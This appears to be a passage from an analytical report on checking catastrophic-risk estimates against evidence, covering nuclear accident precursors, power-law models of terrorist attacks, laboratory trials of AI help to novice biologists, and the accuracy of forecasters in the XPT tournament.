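Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of how often core damage should happen. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, set out the reasoning. A plant's risk model adds up every accident its engineers can imagine, weighted by how often each should begin. The precursor method replaces the imagined beginnings with those that occurred:

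core damage frequency ≈ (sum of the precursors' conditional probabilities) / (reactor-years of operation)

If ten incidents over 100 reactor-years each had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage, the estimated chance of core damage would be one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The method gives an estimate even if no core has ever melted.

### Checking a model with its own probabilities

Travers (1998), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, compared accident rates implied by precursors with those predicted by American plants' own studies. The precursors of 1992 to 1997 implied 1.3 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, while the plants' studies predicted 6.2 on average. Travers told the commissioners that the precursors did not suggest that the plants had underestimated their risk, but were not enough to verify the studies. The yearly precursor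 figure varied almost fiftyfold, from 0.06 in 1997 to 3.0 in 1994.

The precursor sum leaves out accidents that the NRC's models do not cover, which makes it too low. It can also count the same risk twice. Suppose core damage requires both a power cut and a failed generator. Each power cut adds the chance that the generator fails, and each generator failure adds the chance of a power cut, so over time the sum counts this accident twice.

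A more basic objection is that the NRC scores precursors with plant risk models, the kind of model the comparison is meant to test. Suppose a model uses a rate of three losses of outside power per 100 reactor-years, close to the figure used in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022), and a one in 10,000 chance that each loss leads to core damage. It then predicts three core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. If 1,000 reactor-years bring 30 power losses, as expected, and NRC staff score each at one in 10,000, the precursor method also gives three per million. If the true chance is one in 1,000, both figures are ten times too low, but they still agree because the comparison tests only how often power is lost, not how often a loss leads to core damage.

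The NRC claims only a "partial validation" of risk assessment. It says the programme also aims to improve the models used for scoring, which is sensible for safety but makes later comparisons less independent.

The scores also depend on who does the scoring. The first study identified 52 significant events from 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the nuclear industry then evaluated the same events. Both sides gave the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island a probability of 100%, since its core had melted, but otherwise they disagreed. Ayoub and colleagues have since built generic models to measure every plant with the same "ruler". That makes comparisons between plants fairer, but an error in the models would affect the scores of every plant.

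Precursors are better evidence of what a model has left out. Travers reports that about 15% of precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved events or conditions missing from the plants' studies. For 2000 to 2010, Wheatley and colleagues cite a figure of 30% for precursors that the NRC's own models did not capture. Analysts can find such gaps without trusting a model's probabilities, because they only need to check whether the model included what happened.

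### Five meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years

Nuclear power has also had a few accidents that we can compare with the estimates. In about 15,000 reactor-years, five commercial reactors have suffered core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that a risk of one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the limit for new plants under international guidelines, would imply 0.15 expected accidents in that time and an 86% chance of none. The observed rate is one in 3,000 per reactor-year, about 33 times that limit.

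The three Fukushima reactors failed in the same disaster, so counting three accidents is fairer than counting five. If the expected number is 0.15, the chance of three or more is still only about one in 2,000. But the guidelines allow older plants a risk of one in 10,000, which raises the expected number to 1.5 and the chance of three or more accidents to about 19%. So the record rules out the lower risk figure as an average for all reactors since the 1950s, but it is compatible with the higher one.

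*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reaches a harsher conclusion about costs, that the industry underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar nuclear events about a hundredfold. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports risk modellers' reply that most of their studies cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant, so the results should not be compared with a record that includes all events. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone who used the figures as estimates of the total risk.

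Reactors have also changed. The precursor record suggests that the risk of core damage at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and it supports current estimates below one in 10,000. An average over the whole history of nuclear power would hide this drop. Precursors show it because there are enough of them to track over time, but the trend is only as reliable as the models used to score them.

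### Foiled plots as precursors

The equivalent for AI misuse would be a plot that was partly carried out. Suppose investigators uncover 20 plots in ten years in which someone obtained a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help. A panel judges that each plot, given how far it had got, had a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. Those chances add up to 2% over ten years, or 0.2% a year. That is close to the biosecurity experts' 0.3% for all human-caused outbreaks, but the agreement would be very weak evidence if the same experts supplied both figures, and weaker still if the predictor being tested had scored the plots.

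Nuclear engineers can test some of the steps that lead to an accident separately. They know how often pumps and generators fail because plants run them thousands of times, and the risk model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland combines 21,730 such basic events. Nobody has a comparable set of failure rates for the steps of a biological attack, although laboratory trials can measure how well people perform a few of them.

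Plots are also more likely to go uncounted than reactor incidents, because American nuclear plants must report incidents and plotters hide their plans. Two of the 74 reactor incidents accounted for most of the risk. If the risk from plots is as concentrated, missing one or two serious plots could make the estimate of total risk several times too low.

Developers could make better use of foiled plots by using them to find attack methods that the predictor rates as too unlikely. After each arrest, they could run the predictor on only the data from before the plot was discovered and check how much probability it assigns to a plot of that kind. If it assigns almost no probability to a method that someone was already trying, they have found a fault without having to estimate how many people the plot might have killed.

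### From ordinary attacks to 11 September

Terrorist attacks that kill at least ten people are common enough to study statistically. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, 994 of which killed at least ten people. They asked how likely it was that at least one attack in those forty years would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll in New York on 11 September 2001. The next largest attack in the database, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

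Their main model is a power law, in which the frequency of attacks with x deaths falls in proportion to x⁻ᵃ. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least x is then

(x / 10)^−(a − 1)

The exponent a is one more than the tail index used earlier for pandemics and wars. Clauset and Woodard estimated it at 2.4, with an uncertainty of about 0.1. With that value, the formula gives each attack with at least ten deaths a chance of about 1 in 2,600 of reaching 2,749 deaths. Over 994 attacks, the expected number that large is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32%.

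This simple calculation treats the exponent as known. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack, drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed, and fitted a new curve to it. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves that fit the data about equally well, and a second database with a broader definition of terrorism.

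| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Power law, second database | 53% | 12–85% |

Estimates from the first database put the chance of an attack as large as 11 September at 11% to 35%, which suggests that it was not a statistical outlier. Records of attacks that large could not have shown this on their own. But the estimates vary widely, even though each curve is fitted to hundreds of large attacks.

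A forecast also depends on the number of future attacks, which can change quickly. The database records 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, an increase due largely to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For 2012 to 2021, the three curves gave a 19–46% chance of another attack of this size if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but only 4–12% if there were 400. Even at the higher rate, they gave at least a 54% chance of a decade without one, so such a decade would have been weak evidence against the forecasts.

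### How the error grows with distance

A small error in the exponent matters more the further the curve extends. Exponents of 2.2 and 2.6 are each about two standard errors from the estimate of 2.4. For an attack that kills at least ten people, they imply:

| Exponent | Chance of at least 3,000 deaths | Chance of at least 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2.4 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 400,000 |
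| 2.6 | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 2.5 million |

The top and bottom rows differ about tenfold at 3,000 deaths (300^0.4 is 9.8) and about fortyfold at 100,000 deaths (10,000^0.4 is 39.8). These gaps reflect only the uncertainty about the exponent. The choice of curve also matters more at 100,000 deaths than at 3,000, because the log-normal and stretched exponential curves eventually fall faster than any power law.

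Between 1968 and 2007, about 25 attacks a year killed at least ten people. With an exponent of 2.4, the chance of one that kills 100,000 people is about 0.006% a year, roughly a fiftieth of the biosecurity panel's 0.3%. Even an exponent of 2.2 gives only 0.04%. The panel's figure therefore can't have come from extending the record of ordinary terrorism. This doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because it also counted accidents and was forecasting a year with much better biotechnology and AI.

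The choice of method can matter as much when no human decisions are involved. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, compared estimates of the chance of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859. Fitting a curve to modern measurements gave 0.7% per decade, and calculations based on the time elapsed since 1859 gave 4% to 11%.

AI could raise the risk by making attacks more frequent or by making a larger share of them severe. If it doubled the number of attacks without changing how severe they tend to be, it would double the risk at every level of severity, and counts of small attacks would show this fairly soon. If it instead made a larger share of attacks severe, lowering the power-law exponent from 2.4 to 2.2, the chance that an attack kills 100,000 people would rise about sixfold. The standard error of the exponent is roughly (a − 1)/√n, where a is the exponent and n is the number of attacks.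 Detecting the change with reasonable confidence would therefore take about 150 AI-assisted attacks with at least ten deaths each, and a developer would need to know long before that many had occurred.

### When the largest disasters work differently

Extending the curve from small attacks to large ones makes sense only if the same process produces both. A disease, unlike a bomb, can spread from its victims to other people. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. When R is below 1, each initial case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, or 20 if R is 0.95. If R is 1.05, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or public health measures stop it, perhaps after millions of cases. A slight difference in the pathogen can therefore determine whether an attack kills dozens of people or more than any bomb would, and data from a thousand smaller attacks might not reveal that risk.

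Nuclear accidents seem to have a size threshold. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) finds that radiation releases above a certain size tend to become runaway disasters. Researchers call such events "dragon kings", meaning extremes too large for the curve that fits the rest. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* finds the same pattern in a record of 174 accidents, with Fukushima alone accounting for about 60% of their total cost.

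The typical accident can also become milder while the worst ones do not. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of a known problem in complex engineering, where better control suppresses small failures but leads to occasional very large ones. An AI guardrail could have a similar effect if it stopped amateurs but not experts. The number of small attacks would fall, and a developer who extrapolated from them would conclude that the catastrophic risk had fallen by as much.

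In favour of extrapolation, Clauset and Woodard note that the power law held for forty years while weapons, terrorist groups and the international system all changed. They take this as a sign that common processes may produce attacks of all sizes. The argument is reasonable for attacks with bombs, guns and fires that kill up to about 3,000 people. For chemical and biological weapons, they had so few cases that their estimate for an attack the size of 11 September, 2.3% over forty years, had an interval from zero to 8.5%.

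White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, is more cautious about forecasting rare human acts from history. No American president had been assassinated by 1864, so someone extrapolating from that record would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. In 1902, someone extrapolating from those forty years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was one more. White also suggests that different processes may produce different levels of terrorist activity, in which case a single curve would be the wrong model.

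### Bioweapon forecasts that change places

Forecasters can allow for a different mechanism, but then their accuracy on small attacks may reveal little about their accuracy on large ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. As Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, it asked how many bioweapon attacks above two levels of severity to expect by 2050. Adding the median forecasts for attacks by states and by others gives:

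| Deaths per attack | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 3.4 attacks | 2 attacks |
| More than 100,000 | 0 attacks | 0.19 attacks |

The experts expected more of the smaller attacks and fewer of the larger ones. If four attacks each kill more than 1,000 people by 2050 and none kills 100,000, the experts would have the better score on the smaller attacks. A developer who adopted their forecasts for the larger attacks for that reason would be using a figure of zero.

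Taken literally, an expected number of zero means that such an attack is impossible. Some experts may have given the most likely number instead of the average, so the reversal may be partly due to how they read the question. Their other answers don't suggest that they thought large outbreaks impossible. Their median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period this century was about 10%, compared with 4% for the superforecasters. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. With so few specialists, a few unusual answers could also have moved the medians.

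The superforecasters' estimates fall about elevenfold as the death toll rises a hundredfold, which implies a tail index of about 0.5. The terrorist attacks that Clauset and Woodard studied had an index of 1.4, which means that attacks with a hundred times as many deaths would be about 630 times rarer. The superforecasters evidently didn't think biological attacks would follow the same pattern as attacks with bombs and guns. They had little data to check this against, because no suspected bioweapon attack has killed 100,000 people. Participants also disagreed about whether to count attempted and suspected attacks when estimating how often bioweapons had been used.

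### Counting data breaches

Cyberattacks provide many more outcomes to check predictions against than outbreaks do. Suppose a country's privacy regulator receives 800 reports of data breaches in half a month, a rate of 1,600 a month, compared with 200 a month earlier in the year. If the reports were independent, chance alone would rarely move a count of 800 by more than about 60, so a few days of reports would be enough to show that a predictor was off by a factor of two. In practice, one flaw in a popular program can lead to hundreds of reports, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests, but it is still far better than anything available for outbreaks.

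The regulator might suspect that attackers had used AI in many of these breaches without knowing how many. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the figures wouldn't show which systems the attackers used or whether a refusal would have stopped them. As with the Binance theft, a developer could fairly easily score a forecast of the total number of breaches, but not of the number that AI made possible.

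A count like this also treats a stolen customer list and a disabled hospital network as one breach each. If AI mainly lets more people carry out familiar attacks, the monthly total will rise, and a good predictor should forecast the increase. But the total might grow by only one or two reports if AI lets a few skilled groups shut down a power grid for the first time.

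## What have the first proxy tests for AI-enabled biological attacks shown?

Researchers can learn about AI-enabled biological attacks before any occur by testing whether AI gives people the skills an attacker would need. Since 2025 they have compared AI systems with virologists on a written test and given novices AI help in a laboratory. Forecasters estimated what such results would mean for the risk of a large outbreak, and a later survey gives some idea of whether those estimates held up.

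### AI passes a virology test

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran the survey behind the 0.3% estimate for 2028. They asked how the risk would change if AI gained each of thirteen capabilities. The experts' 1.5% estimate was for one of these, AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

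Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030. Williams and colleagues, working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, which was strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

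Taken at face value, this means that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%, but another answer in the survey suggests that the figure was rough. When the experts supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median was 1.25%. This estimate was slightly lower, even though making the virus is a much more direct step towards an epidemic than a good test score. The experts may have seen the test as a sign of much wider abilities, or may not have compared the two answers.

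The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

### From a capability to a yearly risk

When experts give only a single probability, readers can't see how they got from a test result to an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, divides that path into six steps. It covers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and releases it. Its model has separate figures for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. Where the table gives three figures, they are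 in that order.

| Link | Without AI help | With AI help | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000, 20 million and 200 million | Same | Yes, from education statistics |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, 1% and 0.1% | 40%, 11% and 1% | Partly, with trials on safe substitutes |
| Share caught or stopped | Between a third and two-thirds | Same | Partly, by testing defences such as DNA screening |
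| Share who try in a given year | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02 per million | Hardly, as there are so few cases |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | No |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same | Only by comparison with past epidemics |

The first five links give the probability of an epidemic, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. In Righetti's central estimate, AI help would raise the yearly probability from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The probability estimates range from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to almost 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own figures, which led to medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

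Righetti specifies what evidence would show that AI had reached the level in the third column. AI would have to enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus in a randomised trial, and a panel of experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". This is better evidence than a test score because a trial can measure the second link directly.

The final probability depends just as much on the links that a trial can't measure. If 20% of attacks become epidemics, the 0.15% estimate implies about one attack every 130 years, which is too few for anyone to check the share of people who try by counting attacks. Righetti also assumes that AI would double this share among people without doctorates. Without that assumption, the model's central values give an AI-assisted risk at least two-fifths lower. If the estimates for the share who try and the chance of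 an epidemic were each a third of their true values, the final probability would be a ninth of its true value, even if a trial had measured laboratory skill perfectly.

The model's baseline of 0.15% for lone attackers is consistent with the panel's higher figure of 0.3% for all human causes. This agreement is weak support for either figure because the two are not independent. Righetti used data from a forecasting survey to build the model and also helped to write the 2025 survey.

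### Novices in the laboratory

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a large trial of the second link. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the filters that block dangerous biology turned off.

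Participants had eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, to work out how to do five tasks without a teacher. Three core tasks together modelled the work of making a virus, using low-risk materials. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was the share of participants who succeeded at all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for single tasks:

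| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

The figures in the first row represent five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference in success rates was in cell culture, where the AI group's members also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but it became significant when Hong and colleagues left out people who had missed too many sessions.

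Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.35.

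The trial is more informative about the threshold in Righetti's model, a rise of ten percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. That excludes a ten-point rise, at least for these tasks, these novices and the models of mid-2025. If AI multiplied the ability of all three of Righetti's groups by 1.3 and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 0.2%. The range of 0.7 to 2.35 for that multiplier gives a yearly risk between 0.1% and 0.35%, far below the 1% in the AI scenario.

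This calculation applies a result about novices to people with doctorates, and nothing in the trial supports doing that. The tasks were also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial may have understated how much AI could help, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and a determined attacker could spend more than the trial's eight weeks.

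### Why the test and the laboratory disagreed

The AI group had access to o3, the model that had matched the top virologists a few months earlier. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the AI group became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping.

AI helps novices much more on computer-based tests than it did in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 57 novices attempted eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This figure is not directly comparable with the trial's, because it measures correct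 answers rather than completion of three laboratory tasks. Still, a prediction of the trial's result based on the fourfold gain would have been badly wrong.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practising or watching someone else. Hong and colleagues think this may be why videos helped so much. They also suggest that novices ask poor questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong, whereas experts write the questions in a virology test.

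Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the AI models were often at fault. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on molecular cloning, which begins with choices that people can make on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having made the first of these choices correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. The 12 who completed the task were 41% of that group, so the practical part may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed.

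The 41% may be too high, because the people who made the wrong choices might have failed at the practical part anyway. Still, the reanalysis shows that bad advice contributed to the failures, along with poor practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the same trial with newer models could come out differently.

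### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they knew them. The median forecasts across all 77 people were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

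The trial decisively favored a true success rate of 6.6% over 27%, because four successes among 77 people are more than 200,000 times as likely at the lower rate. Distinguishing a yearly outbreak risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5% would take centuries of records. An eight-week laboratory trial is a much faster test, provided that laboratory success is informative about outbreak risk.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of the estimates were 0.005% or lower, and a quarter were 1% or higher. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

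The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately started with an only slightly lower estimate of the outbreak risk, 0.18%, and moved to 0.10%. These ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts were selected by their scores on twelve questions about the trial. Their first estimates varied almost as widely as everyone else's, with the middle half ranging from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

The forecasters then considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models. If about 5% of the AI group succeeded, their median risk of an outbreak was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, it was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. These answers lie close to a straight line:

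outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (share of the AI group that succeeds)

On this reading, 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on novices' abilities, and presumably come from sources such as laboratory accidents and experts. This structure is sensible and explains why a tenfold rise in novices' success would raise the risk only about fourfold.

The line fits the forecasters' first answers less well. Before they knew the result, their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. The line would put the outbreak risk at about 0.7%, but they gave 0.3%. They may have considered the gap between the groups as well as the AI group's success rate. They had originally expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, but the hypothetical repeat kept that figure at about 5%, so the same AI success rate implied a wider gap. Or people may raise their risk estimates more when a question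 asks them to suppose a striking result than when they already expect that result and nobody draws attention to it.

### A condition with at most a 20% chance

The first panel's estimates contain a similar puzzle. Let U be the outbreak and c the condition that AI matches the top virologists. For a single forecaster whose estimates fit together,

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

The last term can't be negative, so P(U) must be at least P(c) × P(U|c). If the risk is 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the condition, P(c) can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. P(c) equals 20% only if an outbreak is impossible without the condition. If the risk without the condition is 0.2%, P(c) is about 8%.

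These estimates were reasonable when people made them. A memo from the Forecasting Research Institute describes the condition as AI getting the result in the first quarter of 2026, and most participants expected it only after 2030, so a 10% chance would have been reasonable. With that chance, the test would have removed about 7.5% of the forecaster's uncertainty about an outbreak by the measure used for conditional trees, which would make it an excellent proxy.

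AI then met the condition about a year early. A forecaster who had given both estimates and learned nothing else relevant should have moved from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, and it fell after the trial.

The two panels were made up of different people, so perhaps nobody changed their mind. Chance differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the gap, because about three-quarters of the second panel gave 1% or less. But the second panel may have been more sceptical as a group, and might have given much less than 1.5% if asked the original conditional question. Surveying the first panel again after April 2025 would have shown whether its members followed their own forecasts.

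The definition of harm also changed. The first survey counted only deaths, while the second counted an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The new definition covers more events, so it should have raised the estimate, which makes the results slightly harder to explain.

A third explanation is that medians need not obey the equation, even if every forecaster does. Suppose there are only three forecasters:

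| Forecaster | Chance of c | Risk given c | Risk without c | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| C | 60% | 3% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |

Each row is coherent, and the medians match the panel's 0.3% and 1.5%, yet the median chance of c is 50%. So the 20% limit, which applies to a person, need not apply to a panel. But this does not explain why the estimate did not change, because once c happens, A moves to 0.2%, B to 1.5% and C to 3%, and their new median is 1.5%.

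The remaining explanation is that the second panel had different information from the first. A conditional forecast is a guide to what people should believe only if the condition is the only relevant news. Some members may have thought that safeguards had improved. The first panel's answers show that safeguards could matter a great deal, although the fall to 0.4% also required a law on DNA screening. Other members may not have heard about o3's result. Many had probably seen AI pass one biology test after another without an attack following, and concluded that such tests meant less than they had thought.

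That last conclusion would be reasonable, but a careful forecaster should have allowed for it from the start. If AI can match virologists on a test and still be of little use to an attacker, the 1.5% estimate should have been lower. People who imagine AI passing a test probably picture it passing because it has become dangerous, and overlook the possibility that the test was easier than it looked.

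The trial later showed that this gap was real for novices using the models of 2025. The gap can't be why the second panel began at 0.3%, because the panel's members did not yet know the trial's result and expected AI to help a great deal. The trial tested only the step from a test score to laboratory skill. Nobody has tested the step from laboratory skill to an outbreak, so the evidence for that step is still Righetti's assumptions and the forecasters' opinions.

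This disagreement matters for a guardrail that relies on such a proxy. A developer who had built the first panel's answers into a harm predictor would have raised the estimated risk fivefold in April 2025, while one who used the second panel's answers would have left it unchanged. Both surveys were respectable, and the developers could not have learned from outcomes which estimate was right because they had only one event to go on.

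### Trials with newer models

AI companies are acting before this link has been established. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models still includes the Virology Capabilities Test among its evaluations of biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the models released in July in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk, with the corresponding safeguards. Acting on an unproven proxy can be sensible when the possible harm is so large, but doing so doesn't make the proxy a better measure of probability.

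Active Site has said that it will repeat its trial, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger effects in future trials as a possibility. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other laboratory trials it lists had only eight and ten participants.

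Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. They used either a version of the company's Beam model or another 2026 model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help, but acknowledged the small sample and one extreme result. Because of these limitations, the trial does not support a conclusion either way. It also had no group without AI, so comparing its two groups could show only which model helped more. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

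Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, so a result of 25% would surprise them much as o3's score surprised the first panel. A repeat of the same size would very probably detect a jump from 5% to 25%. It would need about 2,200 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 7% from 5%.

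## Does accuracy on checkable questions carry over to catastrophes?

The laboratory trial checked one step on the way to an outbreak. Another approach is to check the forecaster's accuracy on ordinary events. If forecasters who predict those well also judge catastrophes well, a developer could choose a harm predictor by its score on questions whose answers are known within a year or two. The XPT, the tournament that produced the bioweapon forecasts described earlier, was partly an attempt to find out whether people's accuracy carries over in this way.

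### The tournament and its first 38 answers

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 participants 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions would be settled within three years, others not until 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. On questions that would not be settled in time, they earned rewards for predicting one another's estimates.

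Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed the views of AI experts or superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened on four tests:

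| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.6 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes.

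Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

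The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Whether a harm predictor beats such a rule on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it predicts harm.

### What a null result from 38 questions can show

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate.

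This does not rule out a link. Even with all 169 people in the calculation, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance. The scores are also noisy measures of skill, which shrinks any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is about the smallest the study could detect. The share may well be low, because there were only 38 questions and several of them depended on the same surprise about AI.

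Asking more questions of the same kind would not solve a further problem. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If worried and unworried people expect the same things to happen by 2024, we cannot use what happens by then to tell which group is right about 2100.

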